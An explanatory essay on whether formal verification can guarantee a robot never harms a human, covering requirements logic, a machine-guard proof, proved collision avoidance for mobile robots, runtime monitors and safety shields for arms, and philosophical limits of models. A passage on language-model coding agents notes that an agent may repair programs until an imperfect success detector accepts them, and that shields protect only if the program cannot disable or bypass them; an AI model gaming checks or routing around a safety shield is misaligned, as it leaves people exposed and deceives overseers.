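# Can formal verification guarantee that a robot will never harm a human?

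## What a safety proof about a robot consists of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. Engineers developed it for computer hardware and software and now also apply it to machines that move among people. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys this work, including verified control algorithms for surgical robots and checks meant to support the certification of pilotless aircraft.

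The guarantee that most people would want from such a machine fits in one short sentence: this robot will never harm a human. No proof can start from that sentence as it stands, because a proof operates on symbols with fixed rules and these are English words. One might try writing it like this:

for every time t and every h: if Human(h), then not Harms(robot, h, t)

The formula is less precise than it looks. The deduction would still be valid if "Teapot" replaced "Human" on every line. The formula is about people only because someone has decided, outside the mathematics, what each term covers. "Robot" could mean an arm bolted to a factory floor, or the arm together with the knife it holds and the software update it will receive next month. "Never" could mean during one shift or over the machine's whole working life. "Harm" might or might not include a bruise. "Human" has to cover everybody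 who could come within reach, whatever they are wearing or carrying.

The software engineer Michael Jackson, in *The meaning of requirements* (1997), calls such a decision a designation, an informal rule for recognising the things in the world that a formal term stands for. For the term Mother(x, y), the rule "x is the mother of y" leaves open whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. "Genetic mother" is better, though even that could fail if genetic engineering combines several mothers in one child. Jackson concludes that recognition rules for the physical world are always imperfect, and that a rule needs to be good enough for the place and period in which the system will operate. "Is a bird" is good enough for a children's zoo but not for the study of evolution. By the same reasoning, a rule for "human" that works inside a fenced factory cell may be useless in a hospital. Jackson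 adds that a claim that a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than the rules that tie its terms to the world.

### Specification, world model, proof and checker

Once its terms are defined, a safety proof needs a few parts, which also appear in recent proposals for "guaranteed safe AI". A specification states formally how the robot must behave. A world model describes mathematically the robot's surroundings and how its actions affect them. The model includes domain assumptions, which are claims about the real surroundings that the proof takes as given, such as that people move no faster than a certain speed. The proof itself is a chain of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from the assumptions or from earlier steps. A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step obeys the rules. It can be small, and anyone who trusts it does not also have to trust the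 person or software that found the proof.

The two main ways to get such a result are model checking and theorem proving. In model checking, a program checks every state the model can reach. It either reports that the property holds in all of them or returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that ends in a violation. This suits controllers with few enough states to check, but each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so thirty variables can produce about a billion. In theorem proving, a person, usually with the help of software, derives the property from axioms by rules of inference. A single inequality can cover infinitely many cases, such as every speed below some limit, but a person often has to supply the proof's key idea.

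Unlike a proof, a test runs the real machine, or a simulation of it, on particular cases. If a dummy hand enters a cutting machine ten thousand times and the blade stops every time, it doesn't logically follow that the blade will stop for a hand that comes in slightly faster. Luckcuck and colleagues hold that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that an autonomous robot is correct. But a physical test includes the real brake, while a proof includes only a description of it. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) write in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* that exhaustive methods need coarse abstractions, while tests can handle the most complex systems but give no formal guarantee. They conclude that developers need a combination, and they think it unrealistic to verify a complete system of robot and human.

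### How assumptions and specification together yield the requirement

A robot's software reads signals and sends commands. Any injury happens at the end of a physical chain that runs through motors, brakes and blades to a person's skin. How can a statement about signals and commands guarantee anything about an injury?

Jackson and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out an answer in the 1990s. Jackson (1995), in *The World and the Machine*, argued that software developers have to attend both to the machine and to the world in which it serves its purpose. The scheme reached its mature form two years later in a joint paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", and Zave has since summed up its message by writing that, for requirements, the environment is the only thing. The scheme has three components:

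- The requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world, such as that no person is injured.
- The domain assumptions, W, describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does.
- The specification, S, describes how the machine must behave at its boundary with the world, in terms of the signals it receives and the commands it sends.

The thing to prove is then

W, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that one can derive what stands on its right from what stands on its left. (Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of W.) *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) applies the same formula to systems with AI components and gives a plain reading of it: if the environment behaves as the assumptions describe, and the specification holds, then the requirement holds. Jackson insists that the derivation use no knowledge of the environment beyond what is written down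 in the assumptions. Anything that the designer silently relied on has to go onto the page, or the proof will not go through.

A machine guard is a simple enough example to work through in full. A cutting machine has a blade at the back of an opening and a row of light beams, called a light curtain, across the front. When something interrupts a beam, the curtain signals a controller, which can cut the motor's power and apply a brake. The requirement is that the blade is never turning when a hand is at it.

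"Stop the blade before a hand arrives" is not a specification, because it breaks three rules that Jackson and Zave (1995) give in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*. A specification may mention only events and states that the machine shares with the world, it may constrain only what the machine directly controls, and it may not depend on the future. The hand's movement is not shared with the controller, which receives only a signal from the curtain. The controller directly controls the power and the brake, but not the blade. And "before a hand arrives" refers to something that has not happened yet. The table gives a version that follows the rules, with figures invented for the example.

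| | Statement | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| R | Whenever a hand is at the blade, the blade is not turning. | the world, as people want it to be |
| W1 | A hand can reach the blade only through the light curtain, which is 400 mm in front of the blade. | the world, as given |
| W2 | No hand moves faster than 2 metres per second. | the world, as given |
| W3 | The signal comes on at most 20 ms after a hand passes the curtain and stays on until the hand is out again. | the world, as given |
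| W4 | With the power off and the brake on, the blade comes to rest within 150 ms and stays at rest. | the world, as given |
| S1 | Within 10 ms of the signal coming on, the controller cuts the power and applies the brake. | the machine |
| S2 | While the signal is on, the controller neither restores the power nor releases the brake. | the machine |

Suppose that a hand is at the blade. It must have come through the curtain (W1), and we count time from the moment it last did so. The hand had to cover 400 mm at no more than 2 metres per second, so it reached the blade no earlier than 200 ms (W2). The signal came on by 20 ms and has stayed on (W3). The controller cut the power and braked by 30 ms (S1) and has not undone either since (S2), so the blade was at rest by 180 ms (W4). The blade was therefore at rest at least 20 ms before the hand arrived, and it is still at rest. This holds for every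 hand and every path that the assumptions allow.

The developer is responsible for only two of the seven lines in the table. "Machine" here means only the part that the developer programs, so the light curtain and the brake count as "world" even though the customer buys them as part of the same product. W3 also depends on an arm following the hand through the beams, which keeps the signal on, so it would be false if a small child climbed completely past the curtain.

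The assumptions differ in whether anyone can make them true. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) follows the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde in separating domain properties, which hold whatever the system does, from assumptions that place demands on some part of the environment. W4 is such a demand, because somebody has to maintain the brake. Nobody can enforce W2 on people's hands, so a manufacturer can at best choose a speed that real hands do not exceed.

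Jackson and Zave's example, a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo, has the same structure. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controller cannot make anyone pay, and it receives no signal when a visitor has gone in, but it can lock the barrier to prevent the push that must come before each entry. Hydraulic damping in the turnstile guarantees at least 750 ms between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 ms more before the next push, so the controller has 760 ms in which to lock. Without the damping, the controller would have no guaranteed time in which to lock, and the proof would fail however good the program was.

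A controller that never starts the blade would also satisfy R, so specifications usually pair safety properties, which exclude bad events, with liveness properties, which require that something useful eventually happens. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car joining a motorway. The safest policy is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road the car might then never join. A robot with its battery removed comes close to satisfying "this robot will never harm a human" because that sentence contains no liveness property.

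### What the model may leave out

The world model in the guard example is crude. It treats a hand as a point that can move in any way below 2 metres per second, including reversing direction instantly, which a real hand cannot do. The proof still applies to real hands as long as W2 is true, because it covers every motion the model allows, and those include every motion a real hand makes.

A model with this feature is a sound over-approximation. It allows everything the real thing can do, so what one proves about the model also holds for the real thing. Let A be the set of motions that real hands can make and M the set that the model allows. The model is sound if M contains A. If every motion in M is safe, then every motion in A is safe too, even if M also contains impossible motions.

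A far more detailed model might include joints and tendons and be fitted to recordings of people working at their normal pace. Its hands never exceed 1.5 metres per second, so they need at least 267 ms to reach the blade. The blade stops within 180 ms, so the proof succeeds easily. But if someone slips and their hand moves at 2.5 metres per second, it reaches the blade after 160 ms, when the blade may still be turning. The proof does not cover this case because the detailed model, though much more realistic than the simpler one, excludes hand speeds above 1.5 metres per second.

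Over-approximation can make a proof fail even when the guard is safe. If the engineer cautiously assumes that hands can move at 10 metres per second, the model's hand reaches the blade in 40 ms and the proof fails, unless the engineer moves the curtain back to 1.8 metres from the blade. The failure would show only that this model is too coarse to prove the guard safe, since the counterexample could be a motion that no hand ever makes. Much of the skill in verification is in finding models that are broad enough to be sound but precise enough for the proof to succeed.

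The light curtain also over-approximates. Its signal comes on for a sleeve, a plank or a cat, so the controller doesn't need a definition of a hand, only the assumption that every hand interrupts a beam. But if the operator has to feed planks through the same opening, the system must distinguish hands from planks, and the operator can lose a finger if it mistakes a hand for a plank.

Jackson and Zave show that a model can also stay sound by leaving unknown behaviour undescribed. They did not know how their turnstile would respond if lock and unlock signals arrived out of order. It might ignore them, jam or break. So they left that behaviour undescribed, which in effect allows all of these outcomes, and wrote a specification under which the controller never sends the signals out of order. The claim that A is contained in M is still a claim about the world, and no deduction inside the model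 can establish it. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith pressed this difficulty in 1985 in "The Limits of Correctness".

### Three separate questions about a proof

There are three questions to ask about a safety proof: whether it is valid, whether its assumptions are true, and whether the formal requirement matches what people meant. Answering one does not settle the others.

A proof is valid if R follows from W and S, which a proof checker can settle. But in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so if two assumptions conflict, any machine can be proved safe. For this reason, Zave and Jackson's conditions for finished requirements work include a second proof, that the assumptions and the specification are consistent with each other. Jureta (2015) quotes the conditions in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. Even consistent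 assumptions can make a proof worthless. If the proof for the guard also assumes that no hand ever enters the opening, R follows with no controller at all. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) warns of this in the automatic construction of controllers, and of a subtler variant in which the system itself can make an assumption false. Suppose the proof assumes that a warning lamp is lit, and the controller operates the lamp. A controller that leaves the lamp dark then satisfies "if the lamp is lit, the blade is safe" while doing nothing about the blade.

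Checking whether the assumptions are true requires measurement. If the guard's brake pads wear until the blade takes 190 ms to stop, the blade comes to rest after a total of 220 ms, and a fast hand can reach it before then. The proof is still valid, and a checker would pass it again, because nothing in it has changed.

It is harder to say what would settle whether the formal requirement captures what people meant. R concerns a turning blade, so it is not violated if an operator cuts a thumb on the stationary edge while cleaning it, or if a splinter flies out of the opening and hits a bystander. Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, to which a misleading indicator on the control panel contributed. The indicator showed a valve as shut when it was open, because it registered only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson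 blames the lack of an explicit designation: nobody had specified what "the valve is shut" meant, so it was easy to build an indicator for something else.

Zave and Jackson, as Jureta quotes them, require proof only of the entailment and of consistency. They require only validation, which they describe as "checked informally", for the truth of the domain assumptions and for whether the requirements express all that the customer wants. Jackson and Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, both think most of the trouble starts in these informally checked parts. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson accepts that some failures of critical systems come from programs that do not meet their formal specifications, but sees good reason to think that most have other causes. Leveson goes further in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight: "virtually all accidents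 involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

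## How a robot is proved not to hit anyone while moving

Collision avoidance is one of the few safety requirements that are easy to write in mathematics. The distance between the robot and the person must stay above zero. This is why some of the strongest proofs about robots among people concern motion. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) developed a series of such proofs for wheeled robots in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*.

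Mitsch and colleagues study the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known steering method. At short intervals, the controller considers the curves the robot could drive next, discards every curve on which the robot could not stop before reaching an obstacle, and picks the most useful of the rest. The researchers prove that every remaining curve is safe, so the controller's choice among them doesn't affect safety.

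### How much room a robot needs to stop

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall with speed v. Its controller makes a new decision at least once every T seconds. In the worst case, the controller has just chosen the robot's maximum acceleration, A, and the robot accelerates for the full T seconds before braking at a rate of b.

While accelerating, the robot covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. Braking from that speed takes (v + AT)/b seconds. The average speed during braking is half of v + AT, so the braking distance is (v + AT)²/(2b). The robot may therefore accelerate only if the gap to the wall is larger than

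vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

Take a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, can accelerate at 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and makes a decision every tenth of a second. It covers about 0.11 m before braking and about 0.30 m while braking, so it needs a gap of about 0.41 m. At 2 metres per second it needs about 1.31 m, more than three times as much, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

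Mitsch and colleagues write ε for the reaction time and group the terms differently, but their condition for stationary obstacles is the same. They keep all the quantities as letters in the proof, so a manufacturer who fits better brakes only has to put a new value of b into the formula, and the theorem still holds. The model treats the robot as a point and accounts for a real robot's size by enlarging every obstacle to match.

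### From one stop to every possible drive

The formula covers one burst of acceleration and one stop on a straight line. A robot that works in a hospital makes thousands of decisions an hour and drives around corners. To cover all of this, Mitsch and colleagues model the robot as a hybrid system, which combines discrete steps, such as the decision to brake, with continuous motion, such as the slowing down that follows. The model has the form

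(control; motion)*

where the star means that the two parts repeat any number of times. The motion part consists of differential equations. They state that the robot's position changes at a rate given by its speed and direction, and that its speed changes at the rate the controller has chosen. Motion lasts for at most T seconds before control runs again.

The control part leaves most choices open. It may pick any curve within the robot's turning limits, and it tests the gap to an arbitrary obstacle. Whatever holds for an arbitrary obstacle also holds for the nearest one, so the model needs no list of obstacles. The theorem has the form

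start → [robot] safe

in differential dynamic logic, a logic for hybrid systems. If "start" is true at the beginning, then "safe" is true after every possible run of the model called "robot". A run may end at any moment, even halfway through a turn, so the theorem covers every moment of every drive.

The proof depends on an invariant, which is a statement that holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. For stationary obstacles, the invariant is that the gap is larger than v²/(2b). In other words, the robot could still stop in time if it braked now. Suppose that it starts at rest, clear of all obstacles. The controller then has three options, and none of them can make the invariant false:

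- It can always brake. A robot that slows from speed v to speed u covers (v² − u²)/(2b), and from then on it needs only u²/(2b) to stop. The gap and the room it needs shrink by the same amount, so the gap remains the larger of the two.
- If the robot has stopped, the controller can leave it where it is. Nothing changes.
- It can choose a new curve and accelerate, but only if the gap exceeds the formula above. After T seconds, the robot has used up vT + AT²/2 of the gap. What remains is more than (v + AT)²/(2b), which is the room it needs to stop from its new speed.

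By induction, the invariant holds after any number of passes through the loop. At 1 metre per second, the example robot needs 0.25 m to stop if it brakes at once and 0.41 m if it accelerates first. If the gap to an obstacle is between those two values, the controller has to brake. The first model allows only full acceleration and full braking, which would make the ride uncomfortable, so Mitsch and colleagues also verify a version that tests the acceleration the controller is about to apply.

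The proof over-approximates curved paths. It shows that the robot cannot leave a square around its last position whose half-width is the distance it has driven, so there is no need to calculate where each curve leads. This is sound but sometimes reserves more space than necessary. A robot driving at 4 metres per second around a circle with a circumference of 2 metres completes two laps in a second and is never more than about 0.64 metres from where it started, yet the simple condition reserves the full 4 metres for that second. A second proved condition covers such cases by using an obstacle's distance from the curve itself.

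Mitsch and colleagues checked the proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The software carried out 85% of the steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants. The proofs cover the algorithm and the motion but not the robot's actual code, which could still contain a programming error. An earlier group used another prover, Isabelle, to show that a C program correctly implements the algorithm, but argued about the motion only on paper.

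### When the obstacle is a person

A person walking towards the robot closes part of the gap while it stops. The example robot takes up to 0.65 seconds to stop, 0.1 before the brakes come on and 0.55 while braking. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.04 m, so the required gap rises from 0.41 m to about 1.45 m. If the person runs at 3 metres per second, the required gap is about 2.36 m.

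Suppose the engineer assumed that people move no faster than 1.6 metres per second, and someone runs. The proof is still valid under that assumption, but it no longer applies to this robot in this corridor. If the robot starts to accelerate when the runner is 1.45 metres away and brakes at the next opportunity, they collide after about 0.37 seconds, with the robot still moving at about 0.55 metres per second.

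Assuming that people move faster would cover runners, but it would also restrict the robot more. In one configuration calculated by Mitsch and colleagues, a robot passing 0.25 metres from the nearest obstacle, as it might in a doorway, can drive at up to 0.63 metres per second if obstacles are stationary, but cannot safely move at all if they can move at 2 metres per second. Poor grip has a similar effect. If the example robot's brakes deliver only half of their rated force, the gap it needs in front of a walking person grows from 1.45 metres to about 2.63 metres. The theorem holds in all these cases, but somebody has to choose the values, and a cautious choice can leave the robot unable to do its job.

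The theorem for moving obstacles also guarantees less than the one for walls. No controller can prevent a person from walking into a robot that has already stopped, so Mitsch and colleagues prove a property they call passive safety. It requires the robot's distance from every obstacle to be above zero whenever the robot is moving, so any contact happens while the robot is at rest. The formula places no condition on a stopped robot. It is satisfied even if a child runs into the robot's steel frame, or if the robot stops at the foot of a staircase and someone coming down falls over it.

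Mitsch and colleagues note that passive safety allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". They therefore also prove passive friendly safety, a stronger property under which the robot leaves others enough room to stop as well. If others move at up to V, react within τ seconds and brake at a rate of at least c, this adds τV + V²/(2c) to the required gap. For example, a person who walks at 1.6 m/s, reacts in half a second and slows at 2 m/s² (invented figures) needs an extra 1.44 m. The proof shows that the other party can stop in time, but it does not guarantee that they will.

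| Property | What the proof guarantees | What it assumes about others | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never touches an obstacle. | Obstacles never move. | 0.41 m |
| Passive safety | The robot is at rest whenever contact occurs. | Nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s. | 1.45 m |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot also stops far enough away for others to stop. | As above, and others react and brake at known rates. | 2.89 m |
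| Passive orientation safety | The robot is at rest at contact, unless the other party came from outside its field of view. | Nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s. | 1.45 m for people in view |

Passive orientation safety suits a robot whose sensors face forwards. The controller must be able to stop the robot within the area its sensors covered when it chose the curve. Anyone who approaches from behind is responsible for keeping clear. This resembles what drivers expect of each other on a road with lanes. But in a crowded ward, where a patient may back into the robot without noticing it, the robot could satisfy this rule and still have a collision that most people would want it to avoid.

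These properties partly define who is to blame, as Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer acknowledge in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*. They argue that "never collide" is often unachievable because others can always cause a collision, and that people usually mean the robot stays safe as long as its surroundings behave reasonably. But reasonable behavior is hard to define. Passive safety blames whoever was moving, so a robot that drives in front of a train and stops there counts as blameless. A rule also can't always assign blame from the moment of impact alone. A car that cuts in and is hit from behind looks, at that moment, just like a car hit by a driver who has fallen asleep, so the model has to record what happened earlier.

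The theorem proves only that the robot is not moving when someone is hit, which protects people less than a guarantee that no one is hit. The weaker requirement is still sensible, because a stationary robot is usually less dangerous than a moving one.

A robot that never moves would satisfy every property in the table, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that safe robots can get somewhere. These proofs need additional assumptions. To show that a robot can cross an intersection, they have to assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, since it could otherwise stop in the middle for ever. A person who stands still in a doorway respects the speed limit in the safety proof but violates this assumption, so the robot remains safe but may never get through.

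### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether the proof's assumptions still hold while the robot is operating, and triggers a safe fallback if they do not. Mitsch and colleagues derive such monitors from their verified models with a method called ModelPlex.

The monitor takes two successive sets of measurements and checks whether the model could have produced the second from the first. If it could not, for example because the robot's position has jumped by a metre between samples or someone nearby is moving faster than the assumed top speed, the monitor stops the robot. Running the model itself would be awkward because it contains differential equations and open choices, so ModelPlex derives a set of inequalities in advance, along with a proof that they capture what the model allows. The monitor on the robot then only has to put the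 latest measurements into these inequalities.

The same technique can check decisions before the robot carries them out. For the passive safety model, the monitor accepts a decision only if it is to brake, stay at rest, or accelerate on a possible curve with a large enough gap. Any path planner can then propose the decisions, and it doesn't have to be verified. This helps a lot in practice because the software that finds good routes is usually far more complicated than the rule that checks whether a route is safe.

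A monitor can detect that an assumption is false only after it has become false. With the runner, it registers a speed of 3 metres per second at the next sample and brakes. The robot did the same in the calculation above and was still moving when they met. It could have stopped in time only if it had already been keeping a distance that allowed for a runner's speed. Monitors work better against slow failures, such as brakes that fade over a month, because the first small violation comes long before an accident. They also check only what the model includes. The models described here have no variable for the edge of a loading dock, so a monitor derived from them would let the robot drive over it.

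Developers can look for such gaps before a robot goes into service. In *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) examined a robot that hands objects to a co-worker. They analysed a hand-built formal model with a model checker, ran the robot's real control code in a simulator, and tested the real robot on an experimental rig. The three methods gave conflicting results at first, so the researchers corrected the models and requirements until the results agreed. Agreement makes it more likely that the formal model is adequate, though all three methods could still miss the same problem.

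### Shields for robot arms

A robot arm poses a harder problem than a cart. It has several moving links, each of which could hit a different part of the body, and its job may be to work within reach of someone's hands. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed a shield for such arms, a program that sits between the controller and the motors and lets a movement through only after verifying it. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, present a version called SARA shield. In every control cycle, it does the following:

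1. It takes the position of the person's body parts from a motion-tracking system.
2. It calculates every position that each body part could reach in the next moments. If a hand can move at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction, then after 0.3 seconds it is somewhere within 0.48 m of where it was, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay.
3. It calculates the space that the arm would sweep through if it took one more step of the intended movement and then braked to a standstill.
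4. If no body part could be in that space at the same time, the arm takes the step. If one could, the arm takes the step only if the contact would be gentle enough. Otherwise it carries out the braking movement that the shield verified in an earlier cycle.

The calculation in steps 2 and 3 is called reachability analysis. Exact reachable sets are generally impossible to compute, so the shield uses larger regions that contain them, which is again a sound over-approximation. The same induction as for the cart shows that the shield works forever. An arm that starts at rest is safe, and from then on it takes a step only if it has a verified way to stop afterwards.

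The shield doesn't depend on where the intended movement came from, so it suits controllers that have learned by trial and error and that nobody can verify directly. SARA builds on an earlier shield that Thumm and Althoff designed for such controllers. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a benchmark for training them in simulation, includes a version of the shield that turns each of the controller's actions into a trajectory and checks it. By default, it stops the arm before a possible collision. For tasks that involve touching, such as handing over an object, it slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second (more than three minutes per metre) before any contact.

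A badly trained controller behind a shield is still safe, but it is less useful because it would keep proposing movements that the shield rejects. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an attempt to avoid this. The researchers trained controllers to reach a target next to a simulated person whose movements came from recordings, then ran them on a real six-jointed arm. With the ordinary shield, the arm completed the task consistently. When the software also replaced or adjusted unsafe actions in advance, the arm could move away from the region the person might reach. Its motion was smoother, and the shield intervened less often.

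The 2024 version gains most of its speed by permitting faster contact. It allows the arm to touch a person as long as the moving link carries less energy than a limit set for that body part. The limit is higher when the body part is free to move away than when it might be pinned against a table, so the shield has to rule out pinning before using the higher limit. It can rule this out if, for example, the person cannot reach the table in the relevant interval, or the space between arm and table is wider than the body part.

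Thumm and colleagues measured how much this helps. Six participants performed five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each in the workspace of a stationary arm. The researchers then simulated how far an arm would have got through its own work next to these recorded movements under different safety methods, compared with an arm with no protection:

| Method | Share of its work the arm completed (blunt tool) |
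|---|---|
| Stop whenever any body part is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Stop at the last possible moment, using reachability analysis | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every possible contact as pinning | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The shield reached 93.7% on a real arm with a person working beside it, while the method that stops at the last possible moment reached 55.9%. The average check took about 0.4 milliseconds, well within the 6 milliseconds between control cycles. So the shield's formal guarantee reduced performance surprisingly little here. The crude fixed zone also comes with a guarantee, but it made the arm nearly useless.

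Two further experiments tested contact. In the first, the robot arm struck a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of five body parts, with four shapes of tool and five trials for each combination. None of the hundred measurements exceeded its force limit. In the second, the arm hit pendulums of different weights, and none of them swung back with more energy than the shield was set to allow. At higher speeds the pendulums received much less energy than the limit, so Thumm and colleagues think their assumption of a perfectly elastic collision may be wrong. For the force tests, they entered the position of the simulated body part by hand. The results therefore support the calculation of the robot arm's energy and the control of its speed, but don't test whether the tracking system would have located a person's arm correctly.

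The guarantee rests on a list of assumptions, most of which Thumm and colleagues set out explicitly:

- The system can measure the person's pose, with a known maximum error and delay.
- No part of the body approaches the robot at more than 1.6 metres per second, a figure from a standard for positioning machine guards.
- The arm follows its planned path to within a known error.
- The person does not actively move into a painful contact, so the two never close on each other faster than the robot itself is moving.
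- The shield has a map that covers everything a person could be pinned against.
- Body parts are no thicker than those of 95% of people, unless someone tells the system that a larger person is present.

In their introduction, Thumm and colleagues claim to guarantee safety under "arbitrary human motion", but their second and fourth assumptions narrow this considerably. Someone who stumbles, or grabs at a falling part, can move a hand faster than 1.6 metres per second and straight into the robot arm. Like passive safety for the cart, the fourth assumption excludes from the theorem collisions that the person causes. Thumm and colleagues do rightly rate each method as provably safe relative to their assumptions.

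The first assumption is perhaps the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. The experiments used a motion-tracking system, while a robot in a shop would have to find people with cameras or laser scanners, whose errors are much harder to bound. If the software fails to detect a person, the shield has no reachable set to check for that person and will verify a movement through the place where they are standing.

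### Robot programs written by language models

*Agentic Intelligence for the Physical World* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems in which a coding agent built on a language model writes a robot program, runs it and fixes what went wrong. In ordinary software development, the agent usually has a test suite it can easily run after every change. A robot program has no such suite, so someone has to run it on a robot or in a simulator to find out what it does. Li and colleagues argue that trustworthy evidence about what programs do is becoming harder to obtain than the programs themselves.

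Trial and repair can make a robot much more likely to complete its task. One system, ASPIRE, raised its average success on a set of simulated handling tasks from 14% to 62% by recording each run in detail and keeping a library of repairs that worked. A further search over candidate programs added 10 percentage points. But these figures measure only task completion, not how often the robot came too close to someone, and a program that works from fifty starting positions may still fail from another.

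Even deciding whether a run succeeded is difficult. One benchmark tested how well thirteen detectors based on vision-language models could judge the outcomes of handling tasks. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that are correctly identified. If an agent repairs its programs until such a detector accepts them, it may keep programs that only appear to work.

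Li and colleagues count formal checks among six ways to evaluate a program, alongside simulator readings, checks written by the model itself, learned judges, human judgement and checks of the physical outcome. A proof about a program may no longer hold once an agent edits a line of it. Proofs about motion avoid this problem because they cover a shield or monitor beneath the program and allow for any decision the program might propose. An agent could rewrite its program a hundred times in a night without anyone having to prove again that the arm stops in time, as long as the program cannot switch off the shield or send commands around it.

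This protection is weaker if the language model also writes the proof's assumptions. The programs that Li and colleagues review include generated descriptions of scenes and robots, and temporal logic formulas that specify what a robot should do. If a generated map of the workspace leaves out a shelf, a shield that relies on the map won't detect that a hand could be pinned against the shelf. Generated goals can be wrong too. One group analyzed failed runs and found that about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or a test that contradicted the instruction. When a formal specification contains such a mistake, a proof checker will correctly confirm that the program satisfies a formula that nobody intended.

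## Why no description of a physical object is complete

If a map of the workspace leaves out a shelf, an engineer can add it. But engineers can't add everything, however patient they are, so they will always have to assume something. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several reasons for this, some of which weaken a safety proof more than others.

### Open texture

In "Verifiability" (1945), the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no finite list of observations can conclusively verify a statement about a physical object. One of his reasons is that people can always add to a description of a real thing. The lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely, in the sense that every other truth about the triangle, such as its area, follows from them. A description of someone's right hand can give its size, its colour and the chemistry of its bones, but it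 will always leave out some true detail that doesn't follow from the rest.

His other reason is that definitions of empirical concepts leave unforeseen cases undecided, a feature he calls open texture. Chemists can define gold precisely, for instance by the lines in its spectrum. Waismann asks what we would call a substance that passed every known test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation. The definition doesn't settle this, because nobody had such a case in mind when writing it. We could add a clause about radiation, but the next surprise might be of a different kind. He also imagines a cat that grows to an enormous size, and one that comes back to life after dying.

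Open texture differs from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because some things are neither clearly pink nor clearly another colour, though a stricter rule could settle these borderline cases. "Gold" may have no borderline cases now, but it has open texture because new ones could appear, and no rule can settle them all in advance.

Suppose a kitchen robot's world model defines a cup as a rigid container, open at the top, that holds up to half a litre. Then somebody brings home a folding silicone cup, which collapses when the gripper closes on it, or a wafer cup, which softens when filled with tea. The engineer can extend the definition after each surprise but can't know that it covers every cup. The same problem applies to the definition of "human being", where a mistake could lead the robot to injure someone.

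How much open texture matters depends on where the robot works and which concepts the proof uses. A factory robot that handles the same twelve parts for ten years may never encounter a doubtful case. A proof that uses no open-textured concepts is also unaffected. For example, the proof for the machine guard doesn't need a definition of a hand.

### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report. The system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar was picking up echoes from the rising moon. An attempt to override the warning failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

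Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, sees no reason to think that proving the system's software correct would have revealed the problem that caused the alarm. The software did what it should have done according to the designers' model, but that model did not include the moon.

Smith's argument starts from the premise that every model is partial. A model of a patient for calculating drug doses includes the patient's weight but not their taste in music. It has to leave out most things, or nobody could calculate with it. But a computer that injects the drug acts on the actual patient, including everything the model leaves out. So a system can act correctly according to its model and still encounter something the model lacks. Smith gives examples from traffic lights. Some detect waiting vehicles by their metal, and bicycles contain too little to trigger them. He also once saw a tractor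 that was only halfway across a junction when the lights changed for the cross traffic, because the tractor was slower than the model assumed.

Smith writes that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. Model theory, the branch of mathematics that program verification grew out of, only explains how descriptions and programs relate to models. A "proof of correctness" therefore shows that two formal objects, a program and its specification, agree with each other, and Smith would rather call it a proof of "relative consistency". Simulation doesn't check the model against the world either, because a simulation runs on a model too.

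Erring on the side of caution works only if the machine has a harmless action to take when a threat is uncertain. The station at Thule, like a light curtain, raised the alarm for more things than its designers intended. When a plank triggers a light curtain, the blade stops and no one is hurt. But the alarm at Thule was itself dangerous, because it could have led to a counter-attack.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objects that a description can leave things out without distorting anything. "There are five oranges in this bowl" omits the colour and taste of the oranges and is still exactly true. He contrasts this with a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel, a separate object that resembles the real aircraft only in some ways, so one has to ask whether the resemblance extends to what matters. That question does not arise for the statement about the oranges, because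 it does not rely on resemblance. Even Euclid's geometry, which relativity has shown to be inexact, is exactly right for a surface of one square metre if one calculates to three significant figures.

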